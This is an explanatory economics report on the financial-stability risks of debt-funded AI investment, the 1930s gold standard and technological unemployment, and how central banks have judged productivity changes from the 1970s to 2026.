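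In the scenario, the credit losses start with software. Zendesk, a real company that sells customer-service software, borrowed about $5 billion from private lenders when investors bought it in 2022. In the scenario, it can't keep up with the payments once AI agents handle customers' questions. Life insurers have invested policyholders' savings in many such loans. The trouble then spreads to mortgages, including those of people who had large salaries and excellent credit scores when they bought their homes. These loans were sound when banks made them, and became unsafe only because the borrowers lost their jobs or earned less.

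Shares in several companies named in the memo, including American Express and the delivery firm DoorDash, fell on the next trading day. Critics answered within days. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, argued that higher productivity lowers costs and raises real incomes, so a collapse in demand would be an unusual result. He also argued that replacing millions of workers would take so much computing power that its price would rise until some of the workers were cheaper again. He noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by about 11% in a year. The economics writer Noah Smith complained that the memo had no explicit model of the economy, which made it hard to check whether the events it described could happen together.

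These are good objections to the memo's depression scenario. Money that companies save on wages may go to shareholders or to customers through lower prices, and a central bank can cut interest rates if spending falls. But neither protects the lenders, because software companies such as Zendesk rely on their own revenue to repay their loans and can go bankrupt even while the country grows richer. The memo's credit losses are therefore more plausible than its 10% unemployment.

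According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*, a Chinese business newspaper's summary of the Fed's figures, household debt is below its historical median relative to the size of the economy, and most homeowners could sell for well over what they owe, although late payments on car loans are unusually common. Today's late-payment data could not reveal the risk in the memo, which is about people who have never missed a payment. Home equity is better evidence, because a family that loses a salary can usually sell the house and repay the bank, though that becomes harder if many families in the same city have to sell at once.

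Loans to software companies and loans for data centres could lose money at the same time, so a fund holding both would not necessarily be protected. If competition made AI very cheap, AI could ruin software companies without earning enough to pay for the data centres. Britain's railways similarly gave the country excellent transport but earned poor returns for shareholders.

### Weak points in the rules

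US accounting rules require a company to record a lease as a liability only when it starts using the property. The rule comes from a 2016 reform that made accounts more honest by putting most ordinary leases on balance sheets for the first time. The gap between signing a lease and recording it mattered little when companies mainly rented buildings that already existed, but more than $1 trillion in lease commitments now falls into this gap. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026), an ECB study, calls these commitments "debt-like in economic terms".

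Companies disclose the totals in notes to their accounts, which is how central banks could count them. It is much harder to work out who would bear the losses, because the debt passes through special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to own a project and borrow for it. In a speech in Milan, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), Fed governor Michael Barr warned that if investors grow nervous, the selling can be worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". In 1847 London's merchants rushed for banknotes because they could not tell where they would get them. Investors who can't see what their funds own could similarly rush to withdraw their money, even from healthy funds.

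Private credit grew quickly after the financial crisis of 2008, partly because stricter rules made risky loans more expensive for banks. Supervisors know less about the funds that took over this lending than they do about banks. The loans rarely change hands, so managers have to estimate their value, and losses may take a long time to appear. But unlike a bank, which has to pay its depositors on demand, a fund can limit withdrawals. Private credit funds were already doing this in 2026, as investors took out more than they put in. These limits prevent forced sales of loans, but investors who need cash will sell other assets.

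Hedge funds are more fragile because much of their borrowing is very short-term. By the Fed's measure, their leverage is the highest since its data began in 2013, and a few funds account for most of it. Many of them borrow in the *repo* market, where a fund hands over government bonds as security for a loan that may last only a day. Suppose a fund buys £100 million of bonds with £2 million of its own money and borrows the rest. If the bonds lose 1% of their value, the fund loses half its own money, and its lenders may ask for more cash or refuse to renew the loan.

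In November 2025, hedge funds' borrowing against British government bonds reached a record of nearly £100 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025). This borrowing has since fallen a little. A fund that loses money on AI shares may have to sell government bonds to repay its loans. Such sales are the main way an AI bust could raise the cost of public borrowing in a country with few AI companies.

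Regulators have meanwhile reduced how much capital banks need. Capital is the money shareholders have put into a bank or left in it, and it absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its capital benchmark for the banking system from 14% to 13% of assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that the Bank said the change would make it easier for banks to lend, and that the new requirements take effect in 2027. The motive had little to do with AI. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published that month, shows that the responsible committee was also answering a request from the chancellor to find ways for finance to support growth.

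In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published eleven months later, the committee announced that it had completed its capital review and warned that AI finance was making stress in one market more likely to spread to others. In November 2025, American regulators also relaxed a limit on how much the largest banks can own relative to their capital, mainly so that banks could hold and trade more government bonds. Barr had voted against the proposal.

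These changes seem to create a small weakness. A bank that meets the new British benchmark still has far more capital than most banks had in 2007, and a bank with spare capital can keep lending when other lenders stop. But the timing is unfortunate, because regulators usually want banks to build up capital during a boom so that they can use it in the bust.

Government finances may be the greatest weakness, because governments provide the rescue when everything else fails. Public debt is rising in most rich countries, which the Bank of England says is "reducing the capacity of governments to respond to future shocks". In several of these countries, interest rates on government bonds are close to their highest in two decades. The causes vary by country and include inflation from higher energy prices and, especially in France, worries about public finances and politics. According to Charles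 Read, Lord John Russell's government cut famine relief in Ireland in 1847 largely because it could not borrow enough. A government today could face the same kind of choice if an AI bust cut its tax revenue while lenders were already nervous.

AI borrowing may be making government debt more expensive. The Bank of England thinks that demand for capital may be raising real interest rates around the world. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, wrote to two members of the European Parliament that hyperscalers' euro bonds had so far had no significant effect on government yields (Lagarde, 2026). Both could be right, since the Bank is describing gradual pressure on all borrowers, while Lagarde is addressing whether one group of bonds displaced another. She expects AI companies to borrow much more in the coming years and told the members that sound public finances were the best protection.

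### Reasons for calm

The hyperscalers, which made most of the promises, are very profitable. Until this year they could pay for much of the construction from their own earnings, so they were financially strong when they began borrowing heavily. The Fed describes the US banking system as sound and resilient, and its annual stress test covers the largest banks' exposures, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

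Much of that $1 trillion is exposure to large technology companies and electric utilities, which are unlikely to default. A 5% loss on the whole amount would be $50 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, earned in 2025. But banks also have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate loans and bonds, and those losses grow if interest rates rise.

Europe's direct exposure is smaller. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that euro-area banks have no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, though they could suffer through their links with other financial firms. FT中文网's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports on an earlier ECB simulation of a severe shock to private credit, in which euro-area institutions had only limited direct losses. The larger losses came afterwards, when the simulated fall in prices for shares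 and risky bonds hurt insurers and pension funds.

A simulation can follow a loan from a bank to a private credit fund much more easily than it can include a guarantee that a chip maker gave to an investment vehicle owned by another fund. Central banks counted most of these guarantees for the first time this autumn. The estimates of direct losses at banks are therefore more reliable than the estimates of the effects that would follow.

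### The telecom bust of 2000–2002

The Fed compares the data-centre boom with the rush to build telephone and internet networks in the 1990s, and says that investment may soon outpace that rush. Telecom companies worldwide borrowed more than $1 trillion in a few years to lay fibre-optic cable and buy mobile-phone licences. Equipment makers lent to their customers, much as chip makers support theirs now. The telephone-equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of credit by the end of 2000. Traffic grew quickly, but capacity grew faster and prices collapsed.

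The largest bankruptcies came after share prices had already fallen a long way. The Nasdaq lost 78% between its peak in March 2000 and October 2002. The telephone company WorldCom failed in July 2002 with about $40 billion of debt, most of it bonds. Yet the recession of 2001 was short and mild, and American banks made record profits in 2002. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Fed, argued that autumn that financial markets had spread the losses from banks to insurers, pension funds and others who could bear them more easily. But banks still bore some of the losses. Citigroup, which had helped sell WorldCom's bonds, later paid investors $2.65 billion to settle their claims.

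This is the best precedent for a bust that stays small, because the investors who lost most had not borrowed to buy the bonds and did not have to sell them. Greenspan's explanation looked weaker by 2007. Many people had taken the mild outcome as proof that spreading risk made the system safe, but banks had used similar methods to hide risks they still carried. Today insurers, bond funds and private lenders again own the riskier slices, much as in 2002. But the Fed's $1 trillion figure includes bank loans to private credit vehicles, so part of the risk that left the banks has returned to them.

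A bust of the same size would also get less help from the government and the Fed now than in 2001, because both have less room to act. The Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, with little inflation to worry about, whereas central banks in late 2026 are raising rates. US federal debt held by the public was about a third of GDP in 2001 and is now about as large as GDP.

Most investors in data-centre debt can wait years for repayment, even if they end up with less than they lent. Hedge funds that borrow from day to day can't wait, and they own many government bonds. If an AI bust turns into a wider financial crisis, it will more likely spread through hedge funds selling those bonds than through data-centre developers defaulting.

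## Fast productivity growth and the gold standard in the Great Depression

The Great Depression, which began in 1929, was the worst slump in modern economic history. By 1933 output per adult in the United States was 39% below trend, and about a quarter of workers had no job. American industry was adopting new technology unusually fast, and many people at the time thought machines had caused the unemployment. Most economists now blame a collapse in demand, which they trace to the gold standard and the decisions of central banks.

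### Electric motors and dial telephones

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power to each machine. Once the machines had their own electric motors, managers could arrange them in the order of the work and move into single-storey buildings. Ford's moving assembly line, introduced in 1913, cut the labour needed to assemble a car's chassis from more than twelve hours to about an hour and a half. Most factories switched to electric power in the 1920s.

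Telephone companies automated the whole occupation of switchboard operator. Operators had connected each call by plugging in wires, but dial telephones let callers work the switches themselves. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, had 32% of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the change was slow because nearly every other part of the business depended on the operators.

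In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field argued that technical progress was faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of American history. He measured it by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. The table gives yearly growth rates he calculated from earlier estimates by John Kendrick.

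| | 1919–1929 | 1929–1941 | 1941–1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private economy outside farming | 2.02% | 2.31% | 1.29% |
| Telephones | 1.60% | 2.01% | 0.53% |
| Electric utilities | 2.51% | 5.55% | 5.87% |
| Railways | 1.63% | 2.91% | 2.56% |

In *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), Field estimates that productivity grew almost 3% a year from 1929 to 1941 and gives three causes: factories finished electrifying, governments built roads, bridges and dams, and companies hired researchers. American companies' research staff grew from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940, and one of these researchers invented nylon.

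Estimates of productivity growth in the 1930s depend on the year in which the period ends. Kendrick stopped at 1937 and found that growth had slowed from 2% a year in the 1920s to 1.6%. But 14.3% of workers were still unemployed in 1937, and productivity tends to look low when factories run below capacity. Field stopped at 1941, when unemployment was 9.9% and war production had barely begun. Even on his 2003 figures, growth was only slightly faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s, so the safer conclusion is that progress stayed fast throughout the slump.

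### How the gold standard spread the slump

Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. In the United States, an ounce of gold cost $20.67. Most countries suspended this promise during the First World War. They restored it in the 1920s because they wanted stable prices and exchange rates, not because of technologies such as electric motors or telephones.

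The Fed raised its main interest rate from 3.5% in early 1928 to 6% in August 1929 to discourage borrowing for share speculation. Americans who had been lending abroad kept their money at home, and gold flowed into the United States. France was gaining gold too. A central bank losing gold had to raise its interest rate or break its promise to exchange currency for gold at a fixed rate, but a country gaining gold did not have to lower its rate. Credit therefore became expensive in countries whose economies were already weak.

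Expensive credit reduced spending, and sellers cut their prices. American consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and farm prices by more than half, but the dollar amount people owed stayed the same. In 1929 a farmer could repay a $1,000 debt by selling 1,000 bushels of wheat at about a dollar each. At the 1932 price of about 40 cents, he needed to sell 2,500. Borrowers defaulted, banks lost money, and depositors rushed to withdraw their savings. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The surviving banks called in loans to build up cash, which reduced spending again.

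Falling prices also discouraged new borrowing. If prices are falling by 10% a year, a 4% loan has a real interest rate of about 14%, because the borrower repays it in dollars that buy more each year.

### What the Federal Reserve did

The Fed could have slowed the collapse by lending freely to banks and buying bonds with new money. It had cut its rate to 1.5% by May 1931 but did little about the bank runs. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that it had plenty of gold but failed to act. Many later economists put more of the blame on the gold standard.

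Events in the autumn of 1931 support the later view. Britain gave up gold on 21 September, and foreigners exchanged their dollars for gold because they feared that America would be next. In October the New York Fed defended the dollar by raising its rate from 1.5% to 3.5% within about a week, although more than 500 banks failed that month. Friedman and Schwartz have a better case for 1930, when the Fed was not losing gold and could have done much more.

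The Fed bought about $1 billion of bonds in the spring and summer of 1932 and then stopped. Another banking panic early in 1933 drained the New York Fed's gold below the legal minimum. Two days after taking office in March, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, and officials reopened only those they judged sound, which ended the panic. He took the dollar off gold in April, and in January 1934 he set a new gold price of $35 an ounce. Cash and bank reserves more than doubled between 1933 and 1939.

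### Countries that left gold early

The best evidence against the gold standard comes from comparing countries by the date they left it. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries and found that those whose currencies had lost the most value against gold by 1935 had generally recovered furthest. By that year, industrial output was above its 1929 level in Britain and Sweden, which left gold in 1931, but still about a quarter below it in France, which stayed until 1936. Leaving gold made exports cheaper and, more importantly, allowed central banks to lower interest rates. It also led people to expect prices to stop falling.

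Countries did not leave the gold standard at random, which weakens any comparison between those that left early and those that stayed. But many left early because investors were already withdrawing their gold, so they started from a worse position, and their faster recovery is hard to explain without the change in policy. One country's devaluation could also take trade from its neighbours. Eichengreen and Sachs argued that this was a reason for every country to devalue together, which would have let them all expand credit.

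### Technological unemployment

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which arose because people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He expected it to be temporary, but others were more pessimistic. An American movement called Technocracy wanted engineers to run the economy, and in April 1933 the Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week to share out the remaining work. As late as January 1940, Roosevelt told Congress that the country had not yet found a way to employ the workers whom efficient industry no longer needed.

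The economist Paul Douglas and others replied that a machine that lowers costs leaves customers, owners or the remaining workers with more money to spend, and that this spending creates jobs elsewhere. But this depends on people spending the money, and they have good reasons to keep it when prices are falling and banks are failing.

The fall in output is the simplest reason to blame demand. If machines had replaced workers while demand stayed strong, the country would have produced as much as before or more. Instead it produced more than a quarter less in 1933 than in 1929. Output per hour rose in several manufacturing industries as production fell, and *Labor productivity during the Great Depression* (Bordo and Evans, 1995) interprets this as the effect of a large drop in demand. Unemployment almost disappeared during the Second World War, when the government bought much of what factories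 made, and it was still only 3.8% in 1948, when the new machines were more common than in 1929.

Some economists instead argue that slumps happen mainly because productivity falls, a view known as *real business cycle* theory. Inklaar, de Jong and Gouma (2011), in *Did Technology Shocks Drive the Great Depression?*, tested this on American manufacturing between the wars. They separated changes in technology from changes in how hard firms used their workers and machines, because a firm that keeps idle staff through a slump looks less productive even if its technology hasn't changed. After this correction, they found no statistical evidence that technology shocks changed hours worked or other inputs. Mathy (2020), in *Mismeasurement of TFP and the Myth of Productivity Shocks*, similarly found that productivity stops rising and falling with the business cycle when he measures it from the output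 of manufacturing workers.

These tests were meant to check the theory that productivity fell, but they also count against the fear that it rose too fast. They are not conclusive, because Inklaar and his colleagues had data for 19 industries only every second year and could have missed short effects. Shingo Watanabe, who used yearly data for the whole economy outside farming, found that better technology reduced hours worked for about a year. That is much too short to explain ten years of high unemployment. In *A Note on Technology Shocks and the Great Depression* (2016), Inklaar and his colleagues point out that Watanabe also concluded that technology did not drive the Depression.

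The concrete industry is an exception. *The Labor Market Consequences of Electricity Adoption* uses geography to identify places where electricity became cheaper for reasons unrelated to the local economy. Concrete makers there used more machinery and produced more per worker, but they cut jobs instead of raising output. This is good evidence of technological unemployment in one industry. But builders were buying little concrete in the 1930s, so firms with lower costs could find few new customers. The same machinery might have eliminated fewer jobs in a boom.

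### The telephone operators

Telephone operators are a better test, because AT&T automated their work city by city, in good years and bad. In 1920 about 2% of working women in America were operators. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company records and newspapers to find when cities switched to dial. They studied 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

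They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow more than 27,000 women who were already operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with neighbours of similar age and background who had other jobs, and with operators in cities that did not switch. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all if their city had switched. Among women of all ages who still had jobs, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch.

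Younger women did much better. In cities that switched, the next generation of women aged 16 to 25 was just as likely to have jobs as before. More became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had never employed any, and more became waitresses. The waitressing jobs paid less, and Feigenbaum and Gross cannot rule out that young women's wages rose or fell by up to 10%.

This recovery failed in the cities where the Depression was most severe. Young women's employment fell there after the switch, and it fell more where the local slump was deeper. This is the most direct evidence of amplification in the episode, since the same machine reduced employment where spending had collapsed but not on average. The slump may not explain the whole difference, because young women also adjusted less well in manufacturing cities, and some of the hardest-hit places were probably manufacturing cities.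 The number of workers involved was also small, since the whole telephone industry employed a little over 300,000 people in the 1920s, less than 1% of American workers.

### The National Industrial Recovery Act

Roosevelt thought that too much competition had driven down wages and prices. During his 1932 campaign he said that a builder of more industrial plants was "as likely to be a danger as a help". His administration prepared the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 partly as an alternative to the thirty-hour bill. The act let firms in an industry agree on codes that limited competition, in return for raising wages and bargaining with unions. Many codes set minimum prices, and some restricted output, new equipment or the working week. By 1934 the codes covered nearly 80% of private jobs outside farming. Officials also paid farmers to plant less.

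According to the economists Beaudreau and Taylor, many people saw these as familiar measures that had already been tried on a smaller scale. The Supreme Court struck down the Act in May 1935, but Congress soon strengthened unions with a new law, and the government tolerated much of the price-fixing. In the year after the ruling, steel companies submitted identical bids to the Interior Department 257 times.

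In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, Cole and Ohanian (2004) argue that these policies prolonged the slump. By 1936 productivity had returned to trend, the banking panics had ended and money was growing fast, so they would have expected a quick recovery. But in 1939 output per adult was still 27% below trend, and manufacturing wages were more than a fifth above trend. In their model, unions and firms share the profits of high prices, and people outside the covered industries cannot get jobs there by offering to work for less. They estimate that the policies explain about 60% of the gap between output and its trend.

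*Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (Eggertsson 2012) reaches the opposite conclusion by starting from an economy in deflation. Short-term interest rates were close to zero and could not go much lower. If people expect prices to fall by 5% a year, a loan at zero interest has a real interest rate of 5%. If the codes lead them to expect prices to rise by 2%, the real rate falls to −2%, so they borrow and spend more. Eggertsson argues that under these conditions, monopolies and strong unions increased output.

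*The Effect of New Deal Policies Revisited* (Ji 2021) shows that Eggertsson's result reverses under different assumptions about how strongly spending and prices respond to each other. The timing also makes Eggertsson's case harder to prove. Roosevelt had already taken the dollar off gold in April 1933, which was enough by itself to make people expect higher prices. Industrial output rose by more than half between March and July, before most codes existed, and fell back in the autumn as they took effect. But some of the early rise came from firms increasing production before the codes raised wages.

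The Act seems to have done more harm than good, but the 60% estimate is probably too high. Its endpoint, 1939, came soon after a second deep recession in 1937–38, when industrial output fell by about a third. Tighter monetary and budget policy probably caused much of that recession. The Levy Institute, an economic research centre, argues that the labour laws did not prolong the Depression at all and that public spending and jobs programmes had a much greater effect on growth.

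The Act is also less clearly an unrelated mistake than the gold standard, because the fear that industry could produce too much helped inspire it. The Act may also have added to technological unemployment. *Behavior of the Labor Market* (2012) cites an argument that its high wages led firms to replace workers with machines faster.

### How much did technology add?

The amplification formula requires estimates of what the gold standard and the Fed's errors would have done without the new technology, and of what the technology would have done without them. America in the 1920s had the technology before credit collapsed. Productivity grew by 2% a year, and unemployment was only 3.2% in 1929. Sweden was one of the most electrified countries in the world and recovered quickly after leaving gold. Poland is closer to the opposite case, since it had little modern industry and stayed on gold until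 1936. Its industrial output fell by more than a third.

Poland also depended on foreign loans and farm exports, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the policy mistakes alone would have caused most of the collapse of 1929–1933. The gold standard was fragile in any case. Bordo and Eichengreen think that without the Depression, governments would have restored it after the Second World War, but it would soon have broken down.

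Technology may have mattered more after 1933, when output recovered faster than jobs. If firms can sell only as much as they did ten years earlier, they need nearly 10% fewer hours of work when output per hour has grown by 1% a year, and 22% fewer when it has grown by 2.5% a year. The faster growth would then have removed about another 12% of the original hours.

That is probably too high, because spending would have been lower without the new technology. Electric utilities and chemical companies were among the few businesses with good reasons to invest. Economists also disagree about the Recovery Act. Cole and Ohanian argue that rising productivity should have helped the recovery and that the Act's codes wasted the opportunity. Eggertsson's reasoning implies that cheaper production could have deepened the slump by adding to deflation while interest rates were stuck near zero. Economists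 have not settled which effect was larger, so even the sign of the amplification in these years is uncertain.

The Depression may therefore be a policy disaster to which technology added little, except for groups such as young women in the hardest-hit cities. If so, it shows that a policy mistake can be catastrophic with hardly any help from technology, but it is weak evidence that technology shocks need a policy mistake to become catastrophic. The 1920s offer some support for the latter claim, since fast progress did not cause mass unemployment while credit was sound. But productivity growth of 2% or 3% a year is a mild test, and much faster change might do great harm even under good policies.

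## Central banks judging a change in productivity: the 1970s, the 1990s and 2026

A central bank can do serious harm by misjudging how fast productivity is growing. It has to guess because nobody can measure how much an economy is able to produce. Officials can see how much firms sold last quarter and how many people they employed, but not how much more those firms could have sold without raising prices.

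The *output gap* is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without rising inflation. When the gap is −3%, some workers and machines are idle, and lower interest rates can put them to use. When it is +3%, firms compete for scarce staff and parts, and prices rise faster. Productivity growth largely determines how fast the economy's capacity grows. If output per hour rises by 2% and people work the same hours, the economy can produce 2% more.

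Officials who overestimate productivity growth see spare capacity that doesn't exist, so they keep interest rates low and cause inflation. If they underestimate it, they mistake healthy growth for overheating and raise rates, which puts people out of work for no benefit.

### A three-point mistake

In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a simple formula that came close to describing how the Fed had been setting its interest rate. One version of it is:

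interest rate = 1 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The 2 is the inflation target. The 1 is the *neutral real rate*, the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Taylor also used 2 for the neutral rate, but many Fed officials have recently assumed about 1.

Suppose inflation is 3% and the economy is producing exactly what it can, so the true output gap is zero. The rule gives 1 + 3 + ½ + 0 = 4.5%. If officials wrongly believe the gap is −3%, they set the rate at 3%, which is zero after inflation. People borrow and spend more, firms can't keep up, and prices rise faster.

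The rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for every extra point of inflation. But if officials never notice their mistake, inflation keeps rising until it reaches 5%. The rule then gives a rate of 1 + 5 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 6%, or 1% after inflation, which is the neutral rate. A lasting error of three points in the output gap therefore adds three points to inflation, even under a sensible rule.

| Officials' estimate of the gap (the true gap is 0) | Interest rate when inflation is 3% | Rate after inflation | Where inflation would settle |
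|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| −3% | 3.0% | 0% | 5% |
| +3% | 6.0% | 3.0% | −1% |

The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which borrowing is too expensive and firms stop hiring. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about one percentage point for every two points of lost output. Holding output 3% below capacity would therefore put roughly 2.5 million Americans out of work today.

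Officials can make a three-point error by overestimating capacity growth by one point a year for three years.

### The Great Inflation

American output per hour outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only about 1.5% a year over the next two decades. Economists still disagree about why growth slowed. Consumer price inflation was below 2% in the early 1960s, but it passed 12% in 1974 and reached almost 15% in 1980, in a period economists call the Great Inflation.

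Most studies of the 1970s used economic data that had been revised for decades. Athanasios Orphanides, then a Fed economist, used the figures officials had at the time. Those figures showed output more than 10% below capacity in early 1975, near the bottom of a recession. Later estimates roughly halved that gap. Officials had assumed that the fast productivity growth of the 1950s and 1960s would continue, and that unemployment of about 4% was normal.

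Orphanides then put the old figures into Taylor's rule, which gave rates close to those the Fed had set. With the revised figures, the rule gave much higher rates. He concluded in *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* that following the rule would not have prevented the Great Inflation. In his view, the Fed relied too heavily on an estimate that nobody could make well, and a policy that reacted less to the gap would have done better.

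Taylor replied that by the early 1970s serious economists already distrusted the official estimates of capacity, which he thought politics had influenced. If so, the Fed could have ignored them too. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler argued in 2000 that the Fed's fault was a weak response to inflation itself. They estimated that before 1979 it raised its rate by only about 0.8 points for each extra point of expected inflation, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose. Orphanides repeated the exercise with the forecasts Fed staff made at the time and found that the Fed had raised rates by more than one point for each point of inflation even before 1979.

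Timing is a harder problem for Orphanides's explanation, because inflation was already close to 6% at the end of 1969, several years before the usual date for the productivity slowdown. Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman from 1970 to 1978, also believed that unions and large companies were pushing up prices, and that high interest rates could do little about it without doing too much harm to the economy. President Richard Nixon pressed him for easy money before the 1972 election. Better productivity data would not have changed Burns's view or Nixon's pressure.

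West Germany's productivity growth also slowed, and it paid the same higher prices for oil, but its inflation averaged about 5% in the 1970s, compared with about 7% in the United States, and never reached 10%. German officials also overestimated their economy's capacity, but from the mid-1970s they set targets for money growth and relied less on the estimated gap between output and capacity. The productivity slowdown alone would have meant smaller pay rises. It led to high inflation mainly where officials kept interest rates low to close a gap they had overestimated.

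Orphanides's account probably explains why competent people kept making the same mistake for years, but the missed productivity slowdown was one of several causes of the inflation. To end it, the Fed under Paul Volcker let its interest rate reach about 20%, which helped push unemployment to 10.8% in late 1982.

### Greenspan's decision in 1996

By August 1996 American unemployment had fallen to 5.1%. Fed staff thought inflation would start to rise if unemployment stayed much below 6%, and official figures showed productivity growing by only about 1% a year. Two Fed governors, Janet Yellen and Laurence Meyer, went to tell its chairman, Alan Greenspan, that interest rates might have to go up soon.

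Greenspan thought the productivity figures were wrong. Companies were paying workers more and earning higher profits, but they were not raising prices much faster. If wages rise and prices don't, profits can grow only if workers produce more per hour. The Fed economists Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman broke the official figures down by type of business and found that measured productivity had been falling for years in a large group of mostly service firms. This was hard to believe because those firms were buying computers and making money.

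The Fed left its rate at 5.25% that September and raised it only once, by a quarter point, in the following two years. Statisticians later raised their estimate of productivity growth in the late 1990s to well over 2% a year. Unemployment fell to about 4% in 2000, while inflation excluding food and energy stayed below 2%. If the Fed had followed its staff's estimate, many of the people who found jobs would have stayed out of work.

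Greenspan deserves credit for testing a doubtful productivity figure against independent evidence on profits and prices. He was also lucky that the dollar rose in the late 1990s, which made imports cheaper, that oil fell to nearly $10 a barrel in 1998, and that health insurance costs grew slowly. These changes would have kept inflation down for a while even if he had been wrong about productivity.

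He also took a smaller risk than it seems. The Fed had doubled its rate to 6% in 1994–95, so even after some cuts the rate was still about 3% after inflation. Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Matthew Shapiro, who called the policy a "growth gamble", argued that it worked partly because people trusted the Fed to undo any mistake and so did not start to expect higher inflation.

Greenspan did not think that fast productivity growth meant rates should stay low indefinitely. By 1999 he was arguing that the productivity boom had made shareholders richer and that their spending was growing faster than the economy's capacity. The Fed raised its target interest rate from 4.75% to 6.5% by May 2000.

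### Warsh and the productivity figures

Kevin Warsh became the Fed's chairman in May 2026. Much as Greenspan did in 1996, he has argued that new technology lets the economy grow faster without inflation. In April he told senators that the country's growth potential was rising (Warsh 2026, *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh*). Axios reported that before taking office he had also suggested that rate cuts were justified.

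He has been more cautious as chairman. Warsh (2026) said in *In Our Time*, a speech to a conference in Wyoming in August, that officials "never see, and can only infer" the supply side of the economy. He declined to commit to anything like Taylor's rule, because economists don't understand the economy precisely enough. He also reported that 54% of the goods and services in the Fed's preferred price index had risen by more than 3% over the past year, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic.

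The latest productivity figures appear to support his argument. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. Output also grew by 4.9%, and hours worked did not change. The Bureau had first put productivity growth at 3.6% and raised it mostly because of a large upward revision to GDP, according to Mutikani's *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

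Growth over a full year is a better guide and much less dramatic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the earlier estimate, which the December release raised to 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the 2010s but almost the same as the average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

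AI may not have caused much of the improvement in productivity so far. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Fed governor Barr (2026) attributed faster productivity growth since the pandemic mainly to firms that invested in labour-saving equipment when workers were scarce, and to a wave of new businesses. He added that AI might only replace the fading effects of earlier inventions, which would keep productivity growth near its old trend.

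Greenspan's test gives a less clear answer now than it did in 1996. *Unit labour cost*, the pay that goes into each unit of output, rose by only 1.8% over the past year, so wages are not driving inflation. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. In 1996 profits were growing while inflation was low, so higher productivity was the natural explanation. In 2026 prices are rising about twice as fast as unit labour costs, so firms may simply be charging more, or paying more for energy and parts.

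### Oil, chips and interest rates

A war with Iran began in February 2026 and cut the supply of oil. *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that by October American petrol prices were more than 37% higher than a year earlier. The higher prices had started to push up air fares and delivery prices, and tariffs were disrupting supplies too. AI also added to inflation. Companies building data centres bought so many chips that computer prices, which had been falling for years, rose by nearly 10% in the year to September. Electricity became more expensive as well.

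Warsh accepted at a conference in Bangkok in October that AI was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). This is close to what Greenspan argued in 1999, when the Fed was raising rates, and it gives little support for cutting them.

The Fed raised its interest rate by a quarter point in September, its first increase since 2023 and less than two months before the midterm elections. In October it held the rate at 3.75% to 4%, though Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack and Governor Lisa Cook voted to raise it again. Warsh said he was not worried that growth was causing too much inflation, partly because productivity was rising (Rainey 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*).

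Annual inflation on the Fed's preferred measure then rose again, from 3.6% in September to 3.8% in October, according to *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, reached 3.3%, the highest in three years. Many of Warsh's colleagues signalled they wanted more interest rate increases, and Fed governor Christopher Waller said a half-point rise was possible.

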